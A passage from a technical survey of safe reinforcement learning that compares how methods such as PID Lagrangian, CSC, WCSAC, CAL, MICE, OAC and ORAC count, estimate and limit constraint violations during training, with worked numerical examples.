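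This view is harder to defend when violations cluster in a few bad episodes. *Saute RL* reports the distribution of episode costs during training for a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal. With the PID method, the average cost was 13.7, but a tenth of episodes had costs of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had costs of at least 83. If violations were independent and had the same average, the worst tenth of episodes would have costs of around 19 or more. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to the state, had an average cost of 0.2 and a 99th percentile of zero, with a slightly lower return.

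Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a budget on average cost is inadequate for hard constraints such as avoiding collisions, because designers usually set it above zero. Their agent estimates the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. Its objective puts more weight on reducing cost, relative to earning reward, when a violation is harder to avoid from the current state. They criticise averaging costs, not training in simulation, so a developer could accept their argument and still ignore violations in the simulator.

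### How researchers count violations

The cost rate is an average over all of training, so safe phases can offset unsafe ones. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by adding up only the excess over the budget after each update. With a budget of 25, a run whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 accumulates an excess of 25 in every second batch, while a run with a steady cost of 25 accumulates none. Ray and colleagues prefer to count all costs because, they argue, equal total costs usually mean equal risk.

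Neither measure distinguishes one long violation from many short ones. Eckel and colleagues' expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) does, because it uses the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of episode length. In the hardest version of their Circle2D task, CPO and WCSAC (an off-policy method that constrains CVaR) both had a cost rate of 0.11. But in the last third of training, EMCC over the worst tenth of batches was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC.

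Dividing by episode length also helps when episodes end early. A one-legged hopping robot that falls over early has little time to accumulate cost, so its total cost is low even if it was unsafe for most of the episode.

EMCC has its own weakness, which is that it can be low even when violations are frequent. An agent that is unsafe on every second step of a 50-step episode never has two unsafe steps in a row, so it scores only 0.02 although half its steps are unsafe. Researchers need to report EMCC together with the cost rate.

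### Primal-dual training of language models

Judging only the final policy is easier to justify for language models, because a harmful answer produced during training need not reach any user. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian scheme to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They collected separate human judgements of how helpful and how harmful answers were, and trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements. They fine-tuned the language model to maximise reward while a multiplier rose or fell with the average cost of its answers.

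A later paper, *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), calculates the best multiplier in advance, which removes the alternating updates. Very cautious answers to some prompts can offset harmful answers to others in an average, so Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) proposed *Rectified Policy Optimization*, which penalises violations prompt by prompt.

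### Training that affects the outside world

The case for ignoring training violations fails if training has effects outside a simulator. A robot that learns on real hardware can injure someone, and a language model that can run code or browse the web during training can affect real computers before anyone has tested the final policy.

Defenders of the view can reply that such cases call for better isolation, not a different learning algorithm. OpenAI's announcement suggests shutting down a factory robot when a person comes too close, or putting a barrier around it. Developers of software agents can cut off network access and replace live services with copies. This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the constraint for protection, because primal-dual agents exceed their budgets while λ adjusts, and CPO's bound permits large violations.

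Isolation also has limits. OpenAI warns that simple physical barriers won't always be possible for systems that operate under a wider range of conditions. A simulator also has to be accurate, because a policy that meets its budget in simulation may exceed it elsewhere. If developers respond by continuing to train the agent after deployment, its safety violations during training affect real people, and there is no longer a separate final policy to test.

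## The view that the cost critic should be pessimistic

An agent that keeps learning after deployment has to stay within its budget while it learns, and a multiplier that rises only after a violation cannot ensure that. Advocates of pessimistic critics attribute many violations to the learned cost critic, which they argue tends to underestimate cost and so makes dangerous actions look acceptable. They argue that designers should bias its estimates upwards wherever it may be wrong.

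### Three uses of the cost critic

The cost critic can influence an agent in three ways. Its slope steers the actor towards actions with lower Q_C, more strongly when λ is high. Its average estimate can replace measured cost in the update of λ. It can also screen actions, so that the agent takes only those whose estimated cost is below a threshold.

Underestimating cost can be harmless when the critic is used to choose between actions but serious when it is used to update λ. Suppose the critic underestimates every action's cost by 1. For the robot choosing between a hazard zone with a cost of 6 and a detour with a cost of 1, the estimates are now 5 and 0. The difference is unchanged, so the robot still switches to the detour at λ = 0.2. But suppose instead that the policy's true cost is 26, the budget is 25 and the critic's estimate is 24. An algorithm that relies on this estimate to update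 λ lowers it when it should raise it.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that cost estimates must be more accurate than reward estimates. A cost estimate has to fall on the correct side of a fixed limit, whereas a reward critic with large errors can still improve the actor if it ranks actions correctly. Methods that set λ from measured costs, such as the PID method of Stooke and colleagues, don't need an accurate cost estimate for that step, but they still rely on the cost critic to update the actor.

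### Why estimates of cost come out too low

Suppose every step has a cost of 1 whatever the agent does, and γ = 0.9. The true discounted cost is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. In each state the agent has two actions, and the critic's estimate for each is off by +2 or −2, independently and with equal probability. The errors average to zero, so the estimate for either action on its own is unbiased.

An actor that seeks low cost picks the action with the lower estimate. At least one of the estimates is 8 three times out of four. The rest of the time, both errors are positive and both estimates are 12. The average estimate of the chosen action is therefore 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 12 = 9, which is 1 below the true value of 10.

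Temporal-difference learning then passes the error on to earlier steps. If new errors of the same size appear at every backup, each update replaces the mean estimate m with

1 + 0.9(m − 1).

Starting from 10, m falls to 9.1, then 8.29, reaches about 4.1 after ten backups, and eventually settles at 1. An average error of 1 in each choice has grown to an error of 9, and the critic predicts a tenth of the true cost.

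Several assumptions in the example exaggerate the effect. Both actions have the same true cost, their errors are independent, more data never reduces the errors, and the actor selects actions by cost alone. If the true costs differ, the bias shrinks as the gap widens and disappears once the gap reaches 4, because errors of this size can then no longer reverse the order. A neural network also tends to make similar errors for similar actions, and if both errors are always equal, choosing between the actions adds no bias.

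The bias also shrinks as λ falls, because an actor that maximises Q_R − λQ_C gives up reward for a lower cost estimate only if λ is high enough. Suppose one of the two actions brings 1 more unit of reward, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The table shows the average error in the cost estimate of the action the actor picks.

| λ | Average error of the chosen estimate |
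|---|---|
| Very large | −1.13 |
| 0.5 | −0.88 |
| 0.25 | −0.42 |
| 0.1 | −0.002 |

When λ = 0, the choice does not depend on the cost estimates, so this mechanism creates no bias. The mechanism is strongest when cost is over budget and λ has risen. Because λ often starts near zero, the earliest violations in training need another explanation, such as a lack of data on harm.

Researchers first studied the same problem with rewards, where an agent that seeks the highest estimate picks actions whose errors are positive. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger extended the argument to actor-critic methods in 2018, when they introduced the algorithm TD3. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, apply it to cost. Imagine taking one small step from the current policy in two ways. Following the slope of the true cost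 Q leads to a policy π, and following the slope of the critic's estimate Q̂ leads to a policy π̂. Each policy is the cheaper of the two according to the function that produced it. If the critic does not overestimate the cost of π on average, then

Q̂(π̂) ≤ Q̂(π) ≤ Q(π) ≤ Q(π̂)

and the critic underestimates the cost of π̂, the policy that the agent actually adopts. The argument fails if the critic overestimates the cost of π, and pessimistic methods aim to bring that about.

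TD3 trains two reward critics and uses the lower of their estimates. The equivalent for cost is to use the higher estimate. In the two-action example, if the two critics' errors are independent, this changes the average error of the chosen estimate from −1 to +0.25, and the mean estimate settles at 12.25 instead of 1. If the critics always make the same error, the second one has no effect.

### Measured underestimation

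Gao and colleagues checked whether real cost critics have this bias. While training CPO and the PID Lagrangian method, they paused at points to run the current policy for 1,000 episodes, and they used the average discounted cost of those episodes as the true value. Both critics underestimated it consistently and by significant amounts in several tasks.

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison for SAC-Lag, the Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, using averages over 100 episodes. They found severe underestimation and poor compliance with the budget in two example tasks. They expected underestimation to be worst in off-policy methods, because a critic that learns from old policies' data has larger errors. The result for CPO and the PID method, both on-policy, shows that old data cannot be the only cause.

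These measurements show that the estimates are too low, but not why. Possible causes include the actor's selection of actions with low estimates, a lack of data, and a critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising. The measurements also do not show that low estimates cause the violations. Testing that requires an ablation, such as the one Li and colleagues ran on their algorithm COX-Q.

### Screening actions by their risk of failure

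One of the earlier attempts to make a critic protect the agent during training did not address underestimation directly. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, wanted an agent to learn about danger where failures do little harm and then use that knowledge on a new task. The practice setting might be a simulator or a slow-moving robot. There the agent trains a safety critic that estimates the probability of failure. The estimate is 1 in an unsafe state, which ends the episode. Everywhere else,

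Q_safe(s, a) = γ × the expected value of Q_safe(s′, a′).

On the new task, the agent chooses only among actions whose estimates do not exceed a threshold ε. The critic also constrains policy updates during training.

Srinivasan and colleagues worried mainly that the critic might become too pessimistic. The critic needs varied examples of failure, so they used soft actor-critic, which explores widely, for the practice phase. But the earliest data come from a nearly random policy, which often follows even a careful action with a reckless one. A critic trained on all the data would rate careful actions as dangerous, so they trained the critic only on episodes in which the agent was already screening its actions.

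The tests covered simulated navigation, a four-legged walking robot and a five-fingered hand that manipulated objects. The method led to substantially fewer falls and dropped objects than standard reinforcement learning and earlier safe methods, and the agents learned the new tasks faster.

However, nothing in this training counteracts low estimates, and screening favours actions with low estimates. With ε = 0.1, an action whose correct estimate is 0.15 passes whenever the critic's error is −0.05 or lower. Discounting also lowers the estimates for distant failures. If γ = 0.9 and an action leads to certain failure 22 steps later, the correct estimate is 0.9²², or just under 0.1, so even a perfect critic would let it through. A γ closer to 1 reduces this effect.

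### Overestimating the risk on purpose

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, removed the need for a practice environment and trained the critic to overestimate the probability of failure. Their method, CSC, needs only a signal that a catastrophic failure has occurred. The critic learns by minimising

α( E_buffer[Q_C] − E_policy[Q_C] ) + ½ E[(Q_C − target)²].

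The last term is the usual temporal-difference error. E_buffer is the average over recorded actions, and E_policy is the average over actions the current policy would choose in the same states. Minimising the loss therefore lowers the cost estimates for recorded actions and raises them for actions the policy favours. This reverses conservative Q-learning, which keeps an agent from overrating the reward of actions missing from its data.

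If the critic were a simple table, the loss would be lowest at

Q_C = target + α(π/β − 1)

where π is the probability that the policy chooses the action and β is its share of the recorded actions in that state. With α = 0.5, the value that the team used, an action with π = 0.3 and β = 0.2 receives an estimate 0.25 above its target. If the two probabilities are reversed, the estimate is 0.17 below the target. CSC therefore overestimates risk on average over the policy's choices, but not for every action. It adds nothing when the policy chooses actions exactly as often as they appear in the data.

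The same critic screens actions. At each step, the agent draws up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The threshold for an acceptable action is

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − V)

where χ is the permitted probability of failure per episode and V is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. With γ = 0.99, χ = 0.03 and V = 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If V exceeds χ, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can meet it, so the agent simply takes the action with the lowest estimate. Choosing the lowest of 100 noisy estimates strongly favours negative errors, so this step partly works against the pessimistic loss.

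Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC in five simulated environments. A point robot and a car had to navigate among traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one environment and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to learn to walk. CSC reduced the failure rate by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher reward. CPO and a method with an ensemble of critics also eventually reached nearly zero failures, but CSC did so much earlier.

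Stricter limits reduced failures but slowed learning. Even with χ set to zero, the agents failed quite often at first because the critic was still inaccurate. Average failures fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. The walking robot started with a controller that could already stand, so the experiment did not cover the period when an untrained robot falls most.

### Constraining the worst outcomes

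CSC estimates a probability of failure, which does not distinguish small costs from large ones. Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), which Yang, Simão and colleagues introduced in 2021, accounts for the size of the cost. *GIN* (2022), a paper on autonomous driving, says the motive is the risk from heavy-tailed cost distributions, in which a few outcomes are far worse than average.

WCSAC's critic predicts both the mean μ of future cost and its variance v, and treats the cost as normally distributed. The constraint then applies to the CVaR of the worst fraction α of outcomes. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives the formula

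CVaR = μ + √v · φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α))/α

where φ is the standard normal density. For the worst 10% of outcomes, the factor that multiplies the standard deviation is about 1.75. A policy with a mean cost of 15 and a standard deviation of 5 has a CVaR of about 24, which meets a budget of 25. If the standard deviation is 10, the CVaR is about 33 and the policy is too risky, even though its average cost is the same.

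The normal distribution fits rare disasters poorly. Suppose that one episode in ten costs 100 and the others cost nothing. The worst tenth of episodes then costs 100 on average, but the formula based on the normal distribution gives 63. A 2023 version of WCSAC replaces the normal distribution with a neural network that learns the quantiles of the cost, which in principle removes this error.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports a test of the normal version on four simulated robots, with a budget of 25, α = 0.1 and three training runs per robot. The average cost of the worst tenth of test episodes was within the budget in every run with HalfCheetah and Ant, but this did not hold in every run with the one-legged Hopper or Walker2d. The test kept λ fixed at 5, whereas WCSAC normally adjusts it, so the results show how well the risk estimate works as a penalty but not how the whole algorithm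 behaves.

Another weakness is that WCSAC adjusts λ according to the critic's estimated risk. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* warns that if the critic underestimates the tail early in training, the penalty stays too weak to prevent violations. A variance estimate offers little protection at that stage because it measures how much outcomes vary, not the uncertainty in the critic's predictions. If a robot has never entered a hazard zone, the critic can fit the data by predicting a mean and variance of zero, which makes the CVaR zero too.

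### Disagreement between critics as a warning

CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, bases its safety margin on epistemic uncertainty instead. It trains several cost critics on the same data, starting from different random weights. They tend to agree where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce. Both the actor and the multiplier then use an upper confidence bound in place of the average estimate:

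Q_UCB = mean + k × standard deviation.

Suppose five critics estimate the cost of a policy at 18, 20, 22, 24 and 26. Their mean is 22 and their standard deviation is 2.8. With k = 2 the bound is 27.7, above a budget of 25, so λ rises. With k = 0.5 the bound is 23.4, below the budget, so λ falls. As the critics' estimates converge, the bound approaches their mean.

A large margin rules out policies that are actually safe, so CAL has a second component, local policy convexification, which helps to shrink the margin. It adds a squared penalty for the difference between Q_UCB and the budget. The effect is to replace λ in the actor's update with

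max(0, λ + κ(Q_UCB − d))

where κ is a fixed positive number and Q_UCB is an average over states and actions. With λ = 1, κ = 0.1 and d = 25, an estimated cost of 35 doubles the weight on cost to 2, while an estimate of 20 halves it to 0.5. This is close to the proportional control of Stooke and colleagues, but it responds to the critic's estimate instead of the measured cost.

For a large enough κ, the penalty makes the problem convex near a policy whose estimated cost equals the budget. Wu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of training with continuous time, changes in the policy and in λ then become steadily smaller near a local optimum. A policy that stays in one region keeps collecting data there, which reduces the critics' disagreement and lets the agent move closer to the true limit. The proof covers stability but not safety, and it applies to every local optimum, so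 the agent may settle at a poor one.

In simulated navigation and speed-limit tasks, CAL outperformed WCSAC and two other off-policy methods when data were limited. It also earned rewards similar to those of leading on-policy methods while using far fewer samples and committing far fewer violations. Without the confidence bound (k = 0), violations rose significantly, and the agent never learned an acceptable policy in two button-pressing tasks. A very large k reduced reward. Without the squared penalty, performance oscillated severely.

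Wu and colleagues also tested CAL on a real advertising platform, where it placed bids for 47,244 advertisers. The aim was to maximise total payments while meeting each advertiser's target return on investment. The bidding policy could change only once a week, so an unsafe policy would have stayed in use for a week. The table shows results from the last two of four weeks, with payments normalised.

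| Method | Payments, week 3 | Targets missed, week 3 | Payments, week 4 | Targets missed, week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC | 0 | 22.6% | 25.6 | 22.7% |
| CVPO | 25.2 | 21.4% | 51.1 | 20.5% |
| SAC-PIDLag | 29.7 | 23.1% | 58.2 | 23.1% |
| CUP | 59.5 | 20.9% | 95.8 | 19.5% |
| CAL | 208.7 | 18.2% | 226.4 | 17.3% |

CAL brought in more than twice as much revenue as any other method and missed fewer targets, so caution did not reduce its revenue below theirs. It still missed more than one target in six. Its payments had also fallen from 656 in the first week, whereas the theory predicts gradual improvement. Changes in the advertising market could explain the decline.

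Like variance, disagreement can be misleadingly low when all the critics lack the same information. In PointButton2, a navigation task in which costs are rare, Wu and colleagues found that CAL's upper bound was not an overestimate early in training. If the critics' training data contain no harm, their estimates can all be near zero, and adding k times their small disagreement barely raises the bound.

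### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues responded with MICE, a method that raises cost estimates near states where the agent has encountered harm, whether or not several critics would disagree about the cost there. MICE uses memory to estimate an "intrinsic" cost, which it adds to the cost from the environment. It can extend either CPO or the PID Lagrangian method.

The memory holds the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. To save computation, MICE first compresses each state with a random matrix that roughly preserves distances. It then compares the current state with its ten nearest neighbours in the memory and computes

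c_I = √(sum of ξ/(distance² + ξ))

with ξ = 0.001. A neighbour at distance 0 contributes 1 to the sum, one at distance 0.1 contributes 0.09, and one at distance 1 contributes 0.001. If all ten neighbours are identical to the current state, c_I is 3.2, compared with 0.95 if they are all at distance 0.1 and 0.1 if they are all at distance 1. The algorithm then normalises these values. The extra cost is therefore high very close to past violations and falls quickly with distance.

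The critic's target becomes

c + βc_I + γQ_C(s′, a′).

A fixed β could make the agent needlessly cautious, so MICE corrects it after each update. It compares the critic's estimate with the discounted cost that the current policy incurred, then raises β if the estimate was too low and lowers it if the estimate was too high. It also multiplies the new β by γⁿ, where n is the number of updates so far, so that the extra cost fades over time. At γ = 0.99, this factor is below 1% after 500 updates.

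The experiments covered four navigation tasks with a point robot or a car and four speed-limit tasks with simulated runners. Each method had six training runs of 10 million steps and a cost budget of 25. MICE exceeded the budget much less than the PID method and CUP, another on-policy method, while its return was similar or better. In the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within the budget throughout training. It was as safe as Saute RL and Simmer, which are designed for zero violations, and earned more reward than either. Its cost estimates were much closer to the true values than those of the baselines.

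The extra cost acts as a safety margin, so Gao and colleagues tested whether any upward bias would work as well. They replaced the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell in every case, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. This result supports targeted pessimism, because raising all estimates by the same amount does not change which action looks safest and so gives the actor no information about where the danger is.

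TD3's remedy, applied to costs by using the higher of two estimates, reduced the underestimation but did not remove it when tested with the PID method in two navigation tasks. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining underestimation to correlation between the two critics. The two-action example fits this explanation, since a second critic helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first critic's. MICE's estimates were closer to the true cost and it had fewer violations, but the comparisons did not include CAL.

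MICE's memory is empty until the agent violates the constraint, so it cannot help the agent avoid a new kind of hazard the first time. Gao and colleagues suggest filling it with existing data in fields such as autonomous driving, where unsafe experience is expensive. They also argue that the memory reduces forgetting, in which a network stops recognizing old dangers and the agent returns to them. As they describe it, though, the memory keeps only unsafe states from the previous policy, so a hazard that this policy avoided would drop out, and the critic could forget it as before.

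### The assumptions behind the guarantees

Several of these methods come with mathematical guarantees, which would matter more than average results to someone deploying a robot. Srinivasan and colleagues state that screening can keep the probability of failure below its threshold "under certain assumptions". One of these assumptions must be that the critic does not underestimate the risk of the actions it allows. The guarantee therefore depends on the critic already being accurate while the agent is still training it.

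Bharadhwaj and colleagues make the effect of errors explicit. With high probability, they prove, the chance that the new policy fails after an update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ)·γε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. The last term is the error allowance from CPO's bound, with ε_C replacing ε and δ limiting the size of each update. A more pessimistic critic has a larger Δ, which lowers the bound.

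The bound falls to χ only if the overestimate cancels the error terms. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the worst possible value, ε_C = 2, because no one can calculate ε_C before the update. With their settings, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, Δ would then have to be at least 28, but they cap the critic's estimates at 1, so Δ cannot exceed 2. Policy updates, as measured by δ, would have to be about 200 times smaller for even the largest possible overestimate to be enough. The bound could hold with a much smaller ε_C, but the agent cannot confirm that in advance.

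They also acknowledge that the guarantee fails early in training. It requires every action to pass the risk threshold, but when none of the 100 sampled actions does, the agent takes the least risky one anyway. In their experiments the guarantee held for most of training, but early on, when the agent most needs protection, the critic was too inaccurate for it to hold.

Another of their theorems limits the total number of failures over T steps to a constant times √(|S||A|T) if χ decreases in proportion to 1/√t. |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Leaving the constant aside, this limit is lower than T only if T is larger than the number of state-action pairs. The car in Gao and colleagues' experiments has 24 sensor readings. Rounding each to one of ten values would give 10²⁴ states, far more than the 10 million training steps. With continuous readings, the number of states is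 infinite, so the theorem sets no limit.

MICE's convergence theorem also assumes a finite problem and a critic that stores its values in a lookup table instead of a neural network. Under those conditions, the estimates converge to the correct values. The proof depends on βc_I fading to zero, so that the update becomes the ordinary one, and it does not rule out underestimation before then. Gao and colleagues also prove a bound on violations after each update. It is tighter than CPO's by the expected total of the intrinsic cost, so the advantage shrinks as that cost fades.

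The theorem also requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, even when the action is unsafe. This is hard to reconcile with safe exploration, and a pessimistic critic discourages unsafe actions. Overestimates of cost can last much longer than underestimates because the actor avoids the actions that would reveal them, whereas underestimates lead the agent into danger, where the costs it incurs correct the critic. Strong pessimism can also flatten the critic's estimates and leave the actor no gradient to follow, a problem the Uncertain Safety Critic was designed to reduce.

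## The view that agents should explore optimistically within the cost budget

Advocates of optimistic exploration think the main weakness of pessimistic critics is that their overestimates of cost go uncorrected. They agree that the learned policy should be cautious, but they want a second policy to collect the data. This second policy tries actions that might be better than currently estimated, within limits set by the cost budget.

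### Aimed exploration compared with wider noise

Suppose the robot circling a cluster of hazards would enter the safe gap through the middle if it changed one steering command by 0.3, and would enter a hazard zone if it changed the command by 0.3 in the opposite direction. With action noise of σ = 0.05, the change needed to enter the gap is six standard deviations, so the robot has about a 1% chance of entering it even once in 10 million steps.

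With wider noise (σ = 0.15), the robot would try the gap on 2.3% of steps, but it would also enter the hazard zone on 2.3% of steps. If it instead kept σ at 0.05 and shifted its average command by 0.2 towards the gap, it would try the gap just as often and learn as much about it, but would practically never enter the hazard zone. This assumes that the robot knows which way to shift, which the algorithms below decide in different ways.

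### Optimistic Actor-Critic

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, developed this idea for tasks without a safety limit. They identified two problems with soft actor-critic and TD3. The first, which they call pessimistic underexploration, comes from using the lower of two reward estimates. This protects the agent from overrated actions, but the lower estimate can have a false peak. The actor then moves to the peak and its noise shrinks, so the agent no longer samples the more distant actions that would expose the error. They found an example of this while training soft actor-critic on the four-legged Ant. The entropy bonus keeps the noise from vanishing, but they argue that it doesn't make the agent explore widely enough around a false peak.

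Their second complaint is that normally distributed noise is "directionally uninformed", because it makes the agent try actions on either side of the average equally often. A policy changes gradually, so its recent predecessors have already tried actions on the side it came from, and the agent learns little by trying them again.

Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic (OAC), collects data with a separate policy that seeks a high upper confidence bound on reward:

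Q_UB = mean + β × standard deviation.

The upper bound is the mean of two reward critics' estimates plus β times their standard deviation. Suppose the critics estimate the gap's return at 6 and 8, and both estimate the detour's return at 7.5. An agent that uses the lower estimates prefers the detour, by 7.5 to 6. With β = 4, the upper bound is 7 + 4 × 1 = 11 for the gap and 7.5 for the detour, so an optimistic agent prefers the gap.

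OAC does not search all possible actions for the highest bound. It follows the slope of the bound from the learned policy's average action, μ_T, to a new average,

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) · Σg/√(gᵀΣg).

Here g is the slope of Q_UB at μ_T, and Σ is the covariance of the policy's noise, which describes how wide the noise is in each direction. The fraction is always one standard deviation of that noise, so g sets the direction of the shift and δ, the cap on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, sets its size. The shift does not change the width of the noise.

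OAC uses the upper bound only to choose actions during data collection. The learned policy remains pessimistic, and in the tuned version it was more pessimistic than soft actor-critic's. Soft actor-critic takes the lower of two estimates, which is the same as subtracting one standard deviation from their mean, while OAC's actor subtracted 3.65 standard deviations.

OAC's clearest gain was on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure and the hardest of the five tasks. It reached a return of 5,033, about 10% more than soft actor-critic's 4,586, although Ciosek and colleagues had not tuned it on that task. The two algorithms performed equally well on Walker2d, and results on HalfCheetah varied too much for a conclusion. In a further test, the exploring policy followed the gradient of the lower bound instead of the upper bound. Performance fell on Humanoid but changed little or not at all elsewhere,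 so most of the benefit on the easier tasks may come from shifting the policy toward actions with higher estimated value rather than from optimism about uncertain actions. In NeurIPS's published reviews, *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor Critic* (2019), one reviewer wrote that the results were "nice, but aren't groundbreaking", and another pointed out that the agent still needed millions of steps.

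Ciosek and colleagues say that the limit on divergence makes catastrophically bad actions less likely, but it can still let an agent violate a safety limit often. Their best setting for √(2δ) was 6.86, which allows a shift of 6.86 standard deviations. If the speed-limit robot had a mean speed of 0.90 and σ = 0.05, that shift would raise its mean to 1.24, and it would break the speed limit on almost every training step.

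### The theory of optimism under a budget

A theoretical result suggests that optimism and a cost budget are compatible in the long run. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, studied problems small enough to list every state and action. Before each episode, their algorithm OptCMDP picks the most favourable CMDP consistent with the data so far and plays the policy that would be best in it. A safe policy looks at least as safe under favourable assumptions, so the algorithm always has a policy that appears to meet the budget, whereas a pessimistic planner with little data may find none.

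They proved that the total excess cost over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from logarithmic factors. Episodes below the budget do not offset episodes above it in this total. If training lasts 100 times as long, the bound on the total grows about tenfold, and the bound on the average excess per episode falls to about a tenth.

The result allows violations during training and guarantees only that they become rarer. The limit also grows with the number of states and the square of the episode length, so it is of little use for a robot with continuous sensor readings. For Lagrangian versions of the algorithm, which are closer to what practitioners use, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the net total, in which safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. They defend their approach by comparing it with conservative exploration, which is stricter and keeps the agent at least as good as a known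 baseline policy throughout learning. They think conservative algorithms perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

### ORAC

McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, brought OAC's exploration to WCSAC, the method that constrains the average cost of the worst outcomes. They argue that such a constraint leaves fewer acceptable policies and makes exploration timid, and in a small maze WCSAC often took neither of the two routes to the goal. Their algorithm, Optimistic Risk-averse Actor Critic (ORAC), shifts the average action along the slope of

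Q_R,UB − λ′Q_C,LB.

Q_R,UB is OAC's upper bound on reward. ORAC computes Q_C,LB from several cost critics, each of which predicts the quantiles of future cost. For each quantile, it subtracts β_C standard deviations from the critics' mean, then averages the quantiles in the highest-cost tail. Averaging over the tail makes the estimate cautious about random high-cost outcomes, while the subtraction makes it optimistic where the critics disagree.

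The weight λ′ depends on the estimated distance from the budget:

λ′ = max(0, λ − (d − Q_C,LB)).

Suppose λ = 1 and the budget is 2.5, in the same discounted units as the critics' estimates. If the cost bound is 2, the weight is 0.5. If the bound is 1.5 or lower, the weight is zero and the agent explores for reward alone. If the bound is 4, the weight rises to 2.5, which pushes exploration towards lower cost.

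The shift starts at four standard deviations and shrinks steadily to zero by the end of training. *Learning Pessimism for Robust and Efficient Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a similar idea, *pessimism annealing*, for tasks without a cost limit. The rationale is that actions with uncertain outcomes are more useful for training the critic but tend to yield less reward, so the agent should take them mainly at the start.

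McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10 per episode. In PointGoal1 the robot had to reach a goal among static obstacles, and in PointButton1 it had to press the correct button while some obstacles moved. They trained each agent in ten runs of 5 million steps, then tested each run on 100 episodes. The limit applied to the average cost of the worst half of episodes or, in a stricter version, of the worst quarter.

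| Task | Episodes constrained | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Cost of those episodes, WCSAC | Cost of those episodes, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | Worst half | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal1 | Worst quarter | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton1 | Worst half | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1 | Worst quarter | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |

ORAC met the limit in three of the four cases and WCSAC in one. In the hardest case, PointButton1 with the stricter version, ORAC exceeded the limit by more than WCSAC did. McCarthy and colleagues describe ORAC's reward in that case as significantly higher, but the difference of 1.1 is small compared with the standard deviations, which are more than 3 for both agents.

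The results also depend on the settings. In PointButton1 with the worst half constrained, ORAC met the limit when β_R, the multiplier in the reward bound, was 4, but the cost rose to 11.7 at 2 and 13.5 at 5. Using eight cost critics instead of five lowered the cost of the worst quarter from 12.7 to 8.2 in the strict version, but raised the cost of the worst half from 9.6 to 14.1 in the version that constrains the worst half. The extra settings had only four training runs each, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

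In CityLearn, a simulation of energy use in buildings, the agent has to keep a building comfortable while drawing as little electricity from the grid as possible. Power cuts occur at random, and the agent can prepare for them only by storing energy in a battery. The cost limit of 720 allowed an average of one degree of discomfort per step over a simulated month, and it applied to the worst 5% of episodes. SAC-Lag, which constrains only the average cost, reached 861 in those episodes. WCSAC reached 700 and ORAC 703, so both met the limit, but ORAC earned a higher reward (−1,299 compared with −1,418). None of the agents coped well with power cuts, during which ORAC left the temperature outside the comfortable range on 65% of steps, WCSAC on 70% and SAC-Lag on 73%.

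All these figures describe the learned policy in tests. McCarthy and colleagues state that ORAC aims for safety at deployment and does not guarantee safe exploration. The weight λ′ discourages cost but does not cap it, so if the slope of reward is steep enough, the shift still leads towards higher cost, even when the estimated cost is already over budget.

### How COX-Q limits the shift

Li and colleagues designed COX-Q to keep optimistic exploration within the budget during training as well. It first chooses the direction of the shift, then its length.

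While the estimated cost is within the budget, the COX-Q agent explores in the direction of higher reward, although the published pseudocode also subtracts λ times the slope of cost. Once the estimate exceeds the budget, COX-Q uses only directions in which estimated reward does not fall and estimated cost does not rise. It starts from g_r − λg_c, where g_r is the slope of the upper bound on reward and g_c is the slope of the lower bound on cost. If that direction breaks either condition, COX-Q replaces it with the closest direction that meets both.

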